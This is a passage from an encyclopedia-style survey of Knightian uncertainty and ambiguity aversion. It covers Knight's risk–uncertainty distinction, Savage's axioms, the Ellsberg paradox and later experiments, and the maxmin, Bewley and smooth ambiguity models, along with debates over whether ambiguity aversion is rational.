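# Knightian uncertainty and ambiguity aversion in economics and decision theory

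## Risk, uncertainty and the Ellsberg paradox

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty for which a decision maker has no basis for exact probabilities. Under risk, by contrast, the decision maker knows the probabilities, as with a fair die. Knightian uncertainty is named after the economist Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in 1921. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known odds over comparable bets with unknown odds. In 1961, the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that show this preference. They conflict with the dominant theory of rational choice, in which a person weighs every option with a single set of probabilities. Economists call this conflict the Ellsberg paradox, and they still dispute how common such choices are and whether a rational person could make them.

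### Knight on risk and profit

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) wanted to explain why profit exists, since competition ought to push the price of a product down to the cost of making it. Firms, however, commit in advance to what they will pay for labour and materials, and sell the product later at a price they have to guess. Their profit or loss is the difference between that cost and the eventual price. Knight argued that profit can survive only where nobody can work out the odds. A firm that knows what share of its ventures will fail, though not which ones, can pool many ventures and treat the losses as a fixed cost. Its competitors can do the same, so the price comes to cover those losses without leaving a profit.

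Knight sorted probabilities by the evidence behind them. A gambler can calculate the chance of a six from the symmetry of the die. Because no two buildings are quite alike, a fire insurer relies instead on counting how many buildings of a given class burn in a year. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no useful class of similar cases to count. Knight called the first two cases "risk" and the third "uncertainty", but admitted that real cases fall at every point in between.

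Knight thought that people facing uncertainty, such as a manufacturer, still form judgments of probability. Where a single case stands alone, he wrote, there is "no difference for conduct" between risk and uncertainty. He gave the example of an urn containing red and black balls. One man knows only the colors, while another knows that there are three red balls for every black one. Knight conceded that in a wager, the first man would have to bet as if red and black were equally likely.

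In their survey *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) take Knight's distinction to be about whether objective probabilities exist, and so about what a firm can insure. They credit John Maynard Keynes, who like Knight was writing in 1921, with the earliest formal account of beliefs that no numerical probability can represent. Keynes doubted, for instance, that a person setting out for a walk always thinks rain more likely than not, less likely than not, or exactly as likely as not. Knight came closer to Keynes's view in one remark, that what people do depends as much on their confidence in an opinion as on the opinion itself.

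### Probabilities inferred from bets

If people act on probability estimates even under uncertainty, an observer might measure those estimates from their choices. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how in 1926. Utility is a numerical measure of how much a person wants an outcome. Suppose that winning a bet on rain tomorrow has a utility of 10 for someone and losing has a utility of 0. If they consider the bet exactly as good as a sure outcome with a utility of 4, their degree of belief in rain is 4/10. More generally, if someone is indifferent between a sure outcome with utility *b* and a bet that gives utility *a* if an event happens and *c* if it does not, their degree of belief in the event is (*b* − *c*)/(*a* − *c*). Ramsey measured the utilities using bets on a proposition that the person thought as likely as not and did not care about for its own sake.

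Ramsey took for granted that people maximize expected utility. The American statistician Leonard Savage managed without that assumption in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage's starting point was the act, an option described by the outcome it gives in each possible state of the world. He laid down conditions of consistency that choices among acts should meet, and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if using one probability distribution *p* over the states and one utility function *u*. The value of an act *f* is then

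V(*f*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)),

summed over all states *s*, and the person picks the act with the highest value. This is subjective expected utility: choose the act with the highest average utility under one's own single probability distribution. The theory lets two people hold quite different distributions. It requires only that each has one.

The sure-thing principle is the most important of Savage's conditions for what follows. It says that a choice between two acts must not depend on states in which both give the same outcome. Suppose a person would choose *f* over *g* on learning that some event had happened, and that *f* and *g* give identical outcomes if it has not. The person then has no reason to choose *g*, and should choose *f* before learning whether the event has happened. Savage also required that a person's choice of which event to bet on should not depend on the size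 of the prize. Under these conditions, asking people which of two events they would rather bet on shows which they think more likely.

This seemed to eliminate Knight's distinction. If the manufacturer's choices satisfy Savage's axioms, an observer can infer exact probabilities from them, however little evidence the manufacturer has, and Knight's unmeasurable uncertainties "would have succumbed to measurement", as Ellsberg put it in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). But the axioms also made it possible to define, as Knight had not, what it means for a person to have no probabilities for certain events. It means that the person's choices about those events violate the axioms, and that the person does not want to change those choices even after thinking it over.

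### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg looked for such cases. In the simpler one, two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. Urn I holds them in an unknown proportion, and Urn II holds 50 of each. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on within either urn, yet they prefer to draw from Urn II whether red or black wins. If these choices reflect judgments of probability, they imply that red and black each have a chance below one half in Urn I, though the two chances must add up to one. Choices changed little when people first drew two or four balls from Urn I and half were red and half black. Ellsberg discovered only later that Knight had imagined the same comparison, and that the usual answers contradicted Knight's guess about how the ignorant man would bet.

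The better-known case uses one urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random. Ellsberg's prize was $100, and we assume a win is worth 10 units of utility and a loss 0.

| Act | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Bet on black | 0 | 10 | 0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
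| Bet on red or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Bet on black or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2/3 |

The commonest answers are to prefer red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". If a person with these preferences were maximizing expected utility under some probabilities *p*, then

10 *p*(red) > 10 *p*(black), so *p*(red) > *p*(black);

10 [*p*(black) + *p*(yellow)] > 10 [*p*(red) + *p*(yellow)], so *p*(black) > *p*(red).

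No probability distribution satisfies both inequalities. The proof holds however the person thinks the 60 balls divide, and a larger or smaller prize would cancel out just as the 10 does. A person who believes the urn holds hardly any black balls could well prefer red to black, but would then also have to prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

The table also shows that the choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle. The bets on red and on black both pay 0 if the ball is yellow. Changing that shared payoff from 0 to 10 turns them into bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Under the principle, this change should not affect the choice between the two bets, but it reverses it.

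The last column suggests an explanation, since in each pair people take the bet whose chance of winning they know. Ellsberg proposed that choice depends on the quality of the information about likelihood, as well as on the value of the outcomes and the likelihood of the events. He called this third factor ambiguity, and held that it is high where information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting. Pessimism about outcomes alone cannot explain the pattern, because all four bets have the same best and worst results, and a person who looked only at those would be indifferent among them. Ellsberg also suggested a decision rule, a forerunner of maxmin expected utility, which values each act by its lowest expected utility over a set of distributions.

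Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He had put the questions to colleagues and seminar audiences under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", and he published no counts. Several leading theorists, including Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms or said they would. Jacob Marschak violated them "cheerfully", while Howard Raiffa felt tempted to violate them and felt guilty about it. Ellsberg was impressed that a number of thoughtful people, some of them previously committed to the axioms, considered the conflict and decided to keep their choices. He included Savage in this group, "when last tested by me", and added that he had been reluctant to test him again. Savage never published a systematic reply, but in a 1962 letter to the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti he allowed that there might be a grain of truth in what Ellsberg was trying to say.

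### Controlled experiments

Ellsberg called for proper experiments, and many followed. Most of the early ones supported him. Machina and Siniscalchi list studies from the 1960s onwards in which most students preferred known odds, and others that found the same among business owners, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives. In 1979 Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson varied the share of red balls in the three-colour urn from 20% to 50%. With hardly any red balls, everyone should take the two bets that include black, and with nearly all red, everyone should take the two that include red. Neither pattern violates Savage's axioms. As the share of red rises, an ambiguity-averse person switches to red in the first pair of bets sooner than in the second, so violations should be concentrated between the extremes. They were, and they were most frequent at 33%, almost exactly the share Ellsberg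 had used.

Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve measured the strength of the effect in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?* (2012), using decks of red, black and white cards in place of the urn. They adjusted the share of red cards from question to question to find two points for each participant: the share at which red and black were equally attractive, and the share at which "red or white" and "black or white" were equally attractive. Someone who obeys the sure-thing principle has the same share at both points, and someone who treats the two unknown colours as equally likely has one third at both. Someone who always assumes the worst possible mixture has zero at the first and one half at the second. The researchers expected ambiguity aversion to account for much of the behaviour, but it was a secondary effect. The assumption of equal chances, which is Knight's rule for the ignorant man, predicted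 behaviour substantially better than its rivals.

Ambiguity aversion shrinks a good deal, but does not vanish, when experimenters ask people to price each bet separately instead of presenting the bets with known and unknown odds side by side.

Ellsberg's examples all concern gains at moderate odds, and he suspected early on that other cases would differ. In his 1962 doctoral thesis, he imagined an urn with ten balls of each of ten colours and another with the same ten colours in unknown proportions. A bet on a single colour has a 10% chance of winning with the known urn. He thought a significant number of people would prefer the unknown urn because the chance there might be much better than 10%.

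Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, used one design to test ambiguity attitudes across gains and losses in 501 participants, most of them young adults. Participants chose a colour before hearing about the task, so they had no reason to fear that the experimenters had stocked the bag against it. They then chose between a bag of 100 chips with a known share of winning chips and a bag with unknown proportions of two colours (for a 50% chance) or ten colours (for a 10% chance). Nine further choices, in which the known share rose step by step, measured how strong the preference was. The amount to win or lose was €20, and everyone began with €20. Each person saw only one kind of bet.

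| Bet | Participants | Chose the unknown bag | At or near neutrality on the list | Chose the unknown bag, near-neutral people excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win €20, 50% chance | 72 | 38.9% | 62.9% | 15.4% of 26 |
| Lose €20, 50% chance | 73 | 47.9% | 77.5% | 64.7% of 17 |
| Win €20, 10% chance | 71 | 57.7% | 70.2% | 71.4% of 21 |
| Lose €20, 10% chance | 73 | 63.0% | 66.7% | 28.0% of 25 |

In Ellsberg's setting of gains at even odds, about 61% chose the known bag. Their aversion was mild. The median participant treated the unknown bag as equal to a known chance of 48%, whereas some earlier studies had found figures near 30%. In the other three groups, no majority of the whole sample clearly avoided ambiguity, and the 289 direct choices in the table showed no significant overall tendency to seek or avoid it.

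When the near-neutral participants are excluded, the rest show a fourfold pattern. They avoid ambiguity for moderately likely gains and unlikely losses, and seek it for unlikely gains and moderately likely losses. Earlier studies had pointed to the same pattern, which makes it more credible than groups of 17 to 26 people would alone. The figures for unlikely losses should still be treated with caution, because the whole group leans towards the unknown bag while the reduced group leans strongly away from it. The "near neutral" category could also include people with a slight dislike of ambiguity. The other 212 participants faced bets that mixed a gain and a loss of €10, and they too showed little general aversion. Only 34.2% took the unknown bag at even odds, but 67.1% did when a loss was likely and a gain unlikely.

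The team later published the study as *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2017), a fair summary of its finding. This matters for economic theory because many models in finance and insurance explain market behaviour by assuming that everyone dislikes ambiguity, and these models often concern losses or rare events. Even the 10% bets may be a poor guide to very rare events. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming In on Ambiguity Attitudes*, ran an Ellsberg-like experiment on very unlikely events and found that people gave them too much weight, and more weight singly than as parts of a larger event. Professional insurers do seem to share the dislike of ambiguous small chances of loss. In 1989, Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther found this dislike in the prices that actuaries and others set for hypothetical policies, and it weakened as the loss became more likely.

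### Compound lotteries and the question of rationality

Raiffa answered Ellsberg in 1961 with an argument that much later led to an informative experiment. It concerns someone who prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". This person is offered a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives the bet on red if heads and the bet on "black or yellow" if tails. The second gives the bet on black if heads and the bet on "red or yellow" if tails. The first toss gives the preferred bet whichever way the coin lands, so it ought to be the better offer. But whatever colour the ball is, each offer wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both give an even chance of the prize. "Something must give!", Raiffa wrote. Ellsberg replied in his thesis that either the coin changed the problem or it failed to make the preference Raiffa wanted compelling.

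Raiffa's argument assumes that people treat a chance of a chance as a single chance by multiplying the probabilities, which decision theorists call the reduction of compound lotteries. In 2007 the economist Yoram Halevy tested whether people who dislike ambiguity also fail to reduce compound lotteries. He added two urns to Ellsberg's original two, with contents determined by a known random procedure. In one, every proportion of red to black was equally likely. The other was equally likely to be all red or all black. Neither of these urns is ambiguous, since a bet on either colour has a 50% chance of winning in both. Machina and Siniscalchi report that the people who correctly valued the compound lotteries as 50% chances were typically also neutral towards ambiguity. Kocher and colleagues point to later work in which attitudes to compound risks varied with likelihood, and between gains and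 losses, much as attitudes to ambiguity do.

So part of what looks like a response to missing information may be a response to chances that come in two stages. Halevy's result does not show why people respond this way. They may multiply the probabilities incorrectly, in which case teaching them the arithmetic should remove the response, or they may understand the odds and dislike two-stage gambles.

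Barring slips and changes of mind, two choices from the three-colour urn can prove that a person is not maximizing expected utility under one probability distribution, but they cannot show whether the person has reasoned badly. The same choices could come from someone who suspects a trick, someone following a habit that works well in ordinary dealings, or someone who has thought hard and does not want to bet on a guess. A single choice that obeys the axioms does not prove that the person used probabilities either. As Ellsberg observed, a person who considers only the worst outcome will also be indifferent between heads and tails.

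Savage offered his axioms as rules that people would want to follow on reflection. On that view, the relevant evidence is what people choose after someone has shown them that their choices conflict with the axioms. In the experiment by Kocher and colleagues, 72.9% of those betting on gains at even odds chose the same way when the pair came up again, but nobody had explained the conflict to them. Ellsberg's account of his colleagues does provide such evidence, though from a small and unusual group. Even if a large majority stood by their choices, this would show only that people reject the sure-thing principle in such cases, not whether they are right to. Raiffa concluded that people needed more training in the axioms.

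## Two models of ambiguity aversion: maxmin and smooth

### Ellsberg's weighted rule

To account for the usual choices from the three-colour urn, Ellsberg described a person who has a best guess about the odds but does not fully trust it. This person also keeps in mind a wider set of "reasonable" distributions, those that the evidence does not confidently rule out. They value each act *x* by

ρ × est(*x*) + (1 − ρ) × min(*x*).

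Here est(*x*) is the act's expected utility under the best guess, min(*x*) is its lowest expected utility over the reasonable distributions, and ρ, a number from 0 to 1, is the person's confidence in the best guess.

For this urn, the best guess might be one third for each colour, while the reasonable distributions put the chance of black anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Let ρ be 1/4, with a win still worth 10. The bet on red has an expected utility of 10/3 under every distribution, so it is worth 3.33. The bet on black has an expected utility of 10/3 under the best guess but 0 under the worst distribution, so it is worth 0.83. "Red or yellow" is worth 4.17 and "black or yellow" 6.67, so the person makes the usual choices. If a few sample draws raised ρ to 3/4, the bet on black would be worth 2.5 and "red or yellow" 5.83, and both preferences would weaken.

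Ellsberg imagined a follower of Savage protesting that the best guess already takes the bad possibilities into account, and telling anyone who uses Ellsberg's rule to stop "whining about how little you really know". He replied that when someone cannot choose among a range of distributions, the rule leads them to acts whose expected utility varies little across that range, while giving up only a modest amount of expected utility under the best guess. He called this conservatism rather than pessimism, because the person does not expect the worst. He also saw that the rule favours familiar strategies over innovations, even very risky familiar ones, because people usually know more about their odds.

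### Maxmin expected utility

With ρ at 0, only the worst case counts. This is maxmin expected utility, and Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out what a person's preferences must be like for the rule to describe them. (The paper appeared in a journal in 1989.) The person has a utility function *u* and a set of priors *C*, and values an act *f* by

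V(*f*) = min over *p* in *C* of Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)).

If *C* contains every distribution that puts red at 1/3 and black between 0 and 2/3, the bet on red is worth 10/3 and the bet on black is worth 0. "Red or yellow" is worth 10/3, and "black or yellow" is worth 20/3. The person judges black and "red or yellow" by different distributions, because the worst case for black is that there are no black balls and the worst case for "red or yellow" is that there are no yellow balls.

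Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms concern mixtures of acts. An even mixture of two acts gives, in every state, a fifty-fifty lottery between the two acts' outcomes in that state. Four of the axioms are standard. First, the person can rank any two acts, and does so without cycles. Second, small enough changes in a mixture do not reverse a strict preference. Third, an act whose outcome is at least as good as another's in every state is at least as good overall. Fourth, the person is not indifferent among all acts.

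Expected utility theory adds the independence axiom, which corresponds to Savage's sure-thing principle in this setting. A person who prefers *f* to *g* must also prefer a mixture of *f* with any third act *h* to the same mixture of *g* with *h*. The urn shows why someone might violate this axiom. The bets on black and on yellow are each worth 0 under maxmin, so the person is indifferent between them. Mixing the yellow bet evenly with itself leaves it unchanged, still worth 0. Mixing the black bet evenly with the yellow bet gives an even chance of winning whenever the ball is not red, so its expected utility is 5 × 2/3 = 10/3 however the 60 balls divide. This mixture is a hedge because the divisions that lower the expected utility of the black bet raise that of the yellow bet.

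Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore replaced independence with two axioms. Certainty independence applies the independence requirement only when *h* has the same outcome in every state, because mixing with such an act provides no hedge. Uncertainty aversion requires that if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. The black and yellow bets satisfy this axiom, since the mixture is worth 10/3 and each bet alone is worth 0.

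The minimum follows from these conditions. Certainty independence implies that an act's value scales and shifts with its utilities, so halving the utility in every state halves the value, and adding 2 in every state adds 2. Uncertainty aversion implies that an even mixture of two acts is worth at least the average of their values. Together, these properties imply that for any act, some linear function equals the person's valuation at that act and is never below it at any other. The other axioms ensure that this function's weights on the states are non-negative and add up to one, so it is an expected utility under some probability distribution. The person's valuation of any act is therefore the lowest of all these expected utilities. The set of distributions is unique if it must include its boundary and all averages of its members.

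Ellsberg's rule is a case of maxmin with a smaller set of distributions. Averaging each reasonable distribution with the best guess, which gets weight ρ = 1/4, narrows the range of probabilities for black from 0–2/3 to 1/12–7/12. The lowest expected utilities over this narrower range are the 0.83 and 4.17 above. A maxmin agent's set can therefore leave out some physically possible compositions.

### Bewley's incomplete preferences

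Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, dropped a different axiom, that a person can rank any two acts. Under his rule, a person prefers one act to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. When the ranking depends on the distribution, the person keeps the status quo, an assumption Bewley called inertia.

In the urn, red is a better bet than black if the chance of black is below 1/3 and a worse one if it is above. Under Bewley's rule, someone who already holds a ticket on either color will therefore not exchange it for a ticket on the other. So the rule is compatible with Ellsberg's choices but does not predict them. It also differs from maxmin when a person already holds an uncertain bet. Someone following Bewley gives up the black ticket only for a sure utility of at least 20/3, because black might be worth that much, while a maxmin agent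 would exchange it for any sure utility above 0.

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, treat Bewley's unanimity rule and maxmin as stages of one decision. They call a choice objectively rational if the person can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the person that it is wrong. The objective ranking may leave some acts unranked against each other, but the subjective ranking must be complete because the person eventually has to choose. Consistency requires every objectively rational preference to be subjectively rational too. Caution requires a person who cannot make an objective case for an uncertain act over a sure one to take the sure one. Given standard axioms for each ranking, these two conditions hold exactly when both rankings come from the same set of priors, the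 objective one by Bewley's rule and the subjective one by maxmin.

Suppose someone can choose between the bet on black from the urn and a sure utility of 1. Under the distribution with no black balls, the bet is worth 0, so there is no unanimous case for it, and Caution requires choosing the sure 1. The same reasoning applies to any sure utility above 0, however small, so the person values the bet at 0. Gilboa and Schmeidler had to assume a preference for hedging, but here it follows from Caution.

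The case for maxmin is therefore only as good as the case for Caution, which Gilboa and colleagues themselves call "a much more demanding assumption" than Consistency. It is hard to see why anyone should be embarrassed to prefer the black bet to a sure utility of 0.01. Without Caution, the subjective ranking can use a smaller set of priors than the objective ranking, as Ellsberg's rule does, or even a single prior from the objective ranking's set.

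### The smooth model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, which appeared in *Econometrica* in 2005, let every distribution count. Their example is a manager whose experts give different probabilities that a venture will succeed, and who trusts some experts more than others. The manager values an act by

V(*f*) = Σ μ(*p*) × φ(Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*))),

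where the outer sum runs over the possible distributions *p*. The inner sum is the act's expected utility if *p* is correct. The weight μ(*p*) is a second-order probability, the manager's probability that *p* is the correct distribution. The function φ is increasing. If it is also concave, so that each extra unit of expected utility adds less than the one before, a low expected utility reduces the total by more than an equally distant high one raises it. The manager then dislikes acts whose expected utility depends on which expert is right.

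For the urn, suppose that φ is the square root and that a person gives equal weight to two possibilities, "no black" and "no yellow". The bet on black has an expected utility of 0 if there are no black balls and 20/3 if there are no yellow ones. The square roots of these average 1.29, and squaring that gives 1.67. This is the bet's certainty equivalent, the sure utility that the person finds as good as the bet. "Red or yellow" has an expected utility of 10 if there are no black balls and 10/3 if there are no yellow ones, and the same steps give a certainty equivalent of 6.22. The other two bets have known odds, so their certainty equivalents are just their expected utilities. The last row of the table shows the hedge between black and yellow.

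| Act | Expected utility, equal chances | Ellsberg's rule, ρ = 1/4 | Maxmin | Smooth, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Bet on black | 3.33 | 0.83 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Bet on red or yellow | 6.67 | 4.17 | 3.33 | 6.22 |
| Bet on black or yellow | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Even mixture of black and yellow | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The last three columns all produce Ellsberg's choices, but the preferences differ in strength. Under the square root, ambiguity lowers the value of the black bet by half and that of "red or yellow" by only 7%, because the square root curves most near zero. With φ(*x*) = −e^(−α*x*), both bets would lose the same amount. Klibanoff and colleagues call this constant ambiguity attitude.

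If φ is a straight line, the person averages the two distributions, assigns each colour a probability of one third, and maximizes expected utility as Savage recommended. The more curved φ is, the closer the values are to those under maxmin. With the exponential function, the black bet is worth 2.79 when α is 0.1, 0.69 when α is 1 and 0.07 when α is 10. As α grows without limit, the value of a bet approaches its lowest expected utility among the distributions with positive weight.

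The models also predict different behaviour in markets. Suppose someone with a sure utility of 20 can buy or sell a small share of the black bet, at a price measured in utility per whole bet. A maxmin agent buys only at a price below 0, sells only above 6.67, and doesn't trade at prices in between. The smooth agent with equal weights will buy a small enough share at any price below 3.33, because a smooth curve is almost straight over a short distance. Economists have used the maxmin agent's reluctance to trade to explain puzzling behaviour in asset markets. The smooth model is easier to analyse with calculus.

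### Belief and attitude

Klibanoff and colleagues presented the separation of belief from attitude as a main advantage of their model. If one maxmin agent has a larger set of priors than another, the first may know less or may be more cautious, and the set alone does not show which. In the smooth model, μ is meant to represent what a person believes and φ how much they dislike ambiguity. An economist could therefore ask how a contract would change if a worker became more averse to ambiguity while beliefs stayed the same. Some finance researchers estimated φ from choices in Ellsberg-style experiments, for use in models of the stock market.

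Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, objected to this use with a thought experiment. In one version, a first urn holds six balls, two labelled *r* and four labelled *b* or *y* in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and its label determines the contents of a second urn, which holds three coloured balls. Label *r* means one ball of each colour, *b* means one red and two black, and *y* means one red and two yellow. People can bet on the label or on the colour of a ball drawn from the second urn.

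An ambiguity-averse person would presumably make Ellsberg's choices in both kinds of bet. But the label determines which distribution of colours is correct, so on Epstein's reading a bet on the label is a bet on *p*. Klibanoff and colleagues assumed as an axiom that people maximize expected utility when they bet on *p*, which rules out Ellsberg's choices in bets on the label. Epstein thought this was backwards, because people know less about the labels than about the colours.

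He then supposed that people learn that the first urn holds at least one *b* and at least one *y*. A bet on black should become more attractive, because it is now less ambiguous. Yet by symmetry *b* and *y* are equally likely before and after the news, so μ is the same. Only a change in φ could then explain the change in behaviour, so φ would not be a fixed trait that researchers can measure in a laboratory and apply to the stock market. Epstein accepted that the model can compare two people with the same beliefs and different attitudes, but denied that it can compare one person's behaviour in different situations.

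Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, replied that Epstein had described the states too coarsely and that a state should specify both the label and the colour. The uncertain distribution then depends on how many of the four unknown labels are *b*. As that number falls from four to zero, the chance of winning a bet on label *b* is 2/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 or 0, and the chance of winning a bet on black is 5/9, 4/9, 1/3, 2/9 or 1/9. With symmetric weights both chances average 1/3, so a person with a concave φ likes both bets less than one with a known chance of 1/3, and likes the label bet least because its chances are more spread out. News that both labels are present eliminates the two extreme cases, which changes μ but need not change φ.

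The reply answers the experiment as Epstein set it up. It also shows that an economist's inferences about φ depend on describing the states correctly, which is easy for urns and hard for an investor whose information nobody else can see. Epstein had anticipated the larger state space. He argued that if the first urn exists only in the person's mind, an economist can always enlarge the states until no test can refute the axiom about second-order bets. Klibanoff and colleagues answered that a model's assumptions need not all be testable in every setting, and that the person's information, not the observed choices, should determine the states.

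Epstein's other experiment uses two urns of red and blue balls, filled independently in unknown proportions. He thought someone indifferent between betting on red from either urn would gain nothing from an even mixture of the two bets, since neither hedges the other. He also expected an ambiguity-averse person to prefer a perfect hedge, red mixed with blue from the same urn, to red from one urn mixed with blue from the other. Maxmin allows both preferences, but the smooth model with a concave φ does not allow them together. Klibanoff and colleagues accepted the second preference but rejected the first because, in their view, mixing the two bets on red spreads the ambiguity over two urns, much as an investor spreads risk over two shares.

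Suppose each urn is equally likely to be all red or all blue, with a win again worth 10. Under the smooth model with the square root, a bet on one urn is worth 2.5 and the mixture 3.64, while under maxmin both are worth 0. The smooth model seems more sensible here, since the mixture is sure to lose only if both urns are the wrong color. Klibanoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji, who helped create the smooth model, in which ambiguity-averse people tended to value such mixtures.

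Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, rebuilt the smooth model without any axiom about bets on distributions. They assume that the person thinks the correct distribution is identifiable, meaning that the full state of the world would reveal it. For the urn, the state includes the composition, which anyone can check afterwards by emptying the urn. The events for which the person obeys the sure-thing principle represent the missing information. Once the urn's composition is given, for instance, no ambiguity remains. Denti and Pomatto can then recover the set of distributions, μ and φ from choices among ordinary acts, with φ unique up to the choice of scale.

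This answers much of Epstein's objection, because belief and attitude now have a basis in choices that an economist could in principle observe. But the result covers only identifiable distributions, and it requires a μ that gives no single distribution positive weight, which excludes the two-composition example in the table. It also does not show that a person's φ stays the same from one decision to the next. Only data on people in several settings could establish that.

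### Where the priors come from

In an urn experiment, the instructions supply the set of priors, but for a new medicine or a climate policy, someone has to choose the set, and the axioms give little help. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person who obeys their axioms acts as if using some set, which could contain a single prior or every possible one. The set describes the person's choices and need not match the evidence. Gilboa and colleagues add that even "hard evidence" is partly a matter of judgment, and compare this judgment to a statistician's choice of significance level.

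The choice of distributions matters a great deal under maxmin. Suppose an adviser is confident that the urn holds 30 balls of each colour, but cannot quite rule out that it has no black balls. Including that second distribution lowers the maxmin value of the black bet from 3.33 to 0. In the smooth model with a square root, giving it a weight of 1% lowers the value only to 3.27.

The smooth model requires that 1%, but a person who could not assign a probability to drawing black may find it no easier to assign one to the urn's composition. If they can, it is unclear why they should not use those probabilities to average the distributions and then apply Savage's theory. Denti and Pomatto raise the related worry that, if second-order probabilities express only a person's confidence in their own beliefs, nothing explains why the person should stop at the second order instead of going on to a third.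 They avoid this problem by interpreting μ as a probability over facts, such as what an urn contains or how a virus spreads. This interpretation works best where repeated observations could eventually show which distribution is correct.

Both models also assume that the correct distribution is among those the person considers. The rules of the urn guarantee this, but a central bank's models for forecasting inflation may all be wrong. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, therefore distinguish doubt about which model is right from doubt about whether any is right, and build preferences that include both.

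## Whether ambiguity aversion is rational

### Beliefs without evidence

Raiffa recommended more training in Savage's axioms for people who violated them. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argued in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* that a person can satisfy every axiom and still hold absurd beliefs. Someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless will stay certain whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. The axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent, but on this view a rational person also needs reasons for the beliefs behind those choices.

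Gilboa and colleagues' main example is a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborn babies. The vaccine would prevent deaths from a virus but may cause some deaths itself, and nobody knows either probability. Because so many babies are involved, some will probably die whatever the official decides, and the official will have to face their parents. Savage's theory requires the official to assign exact probabilities, but no evidence supports one number over nearby ones. Gilboa and colleagues think it would be irrational to pick a number arbitrarily and base a decision about lives on it.

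Giving every possibility an equal chance does not solve the problem, because the answer depends on how one lists the possibilities. Suppose a stranger asks whether all "cydophines" are "abordites", two words that mean nothing to you. You might say the chance is one half. But if you list four ways the two classes might be related (either could contain the other, they could be disjoint, or they could be logically independent) and give each an equal chance, the answer is one quarter.

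The official could instead follow a default, as in Bewley's rule, or judge each option by its worst case, as in maxmin. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that a default favours the status quo and that maxmin violates the sure-thing principle. They conclude that there may be no perfectly rational choice, and that violating that principle may be less irrational than inventing a probability.

This argument is stronger for the vaccine than for Ellsberg's three-colour urn. The urn's states are the three colours, and looking at the ball shows which one occurred. In the official's problem, a state has to specify what would happen with the vaccine and what would happen without it, and nobody can observe both for the same babies. Gilboa and colleagues themselves find Savage's axioms more reasonable when the states are given in the problem. Even if the official has no reason to adopt any single distribution,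 that does not mean they should consider only the worst one.

### The critics' test

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argued in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour most economists would call "absurd or irrational". An earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), took its test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler. Under this test, a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after someone explains its consequences without giving new information. People who judge an event less likely than one of its parts fail it, because they are embarrassed once they see the mistake.

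Some of Ellsberg's colleagues passed a version of the test, but they had considered only single bets. Al-Najjar and Weinstein added the premise that the test must also cover decisions made in stages, with new information arriving in between, as in most economic applications.

Take a maxmin agent and the three-colour urn. Before the draw, the agent values "black or yellow" at 20/3 and "red or yellow" at 10/3. Someone then draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow. The agent updates prior by prior, which means applying Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in the set. If a distribution gave black a chance of *q*, the chance of red after the news is

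(1/3) / (1/3 + *q*).

As *q* runs from 0 to 2/3, the chance of red falls from 1 to 1/3 and the chance of black rises from 0 to 2/3. In the worst case, red is now worth 10/3 and black is worth 0. The agent who planned to bet on black now wants to switch to red, because the news has ruled out yellow, which had been a hedge for black.

The same problem arises in other models and under other updating rules. Once the agent learns that yellow is impossible, a ticket on "black or yellow" is equivalent to a ticket on black, and "red or yellow" is equivalent to red. An agent who chooses only by what can still happen, a property called consequentialism, must therefore rank red and black the same way whether or not yellow would have paid. But in Ellsberg's choices the ranking reverses when yellow also pays, so whichever colour the agent prefers after the news, one of the two original plans is no longer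 attractive. The agent therefore lacks dynamic consistency, which means still wanting to carry out the plan that looked best at the start.

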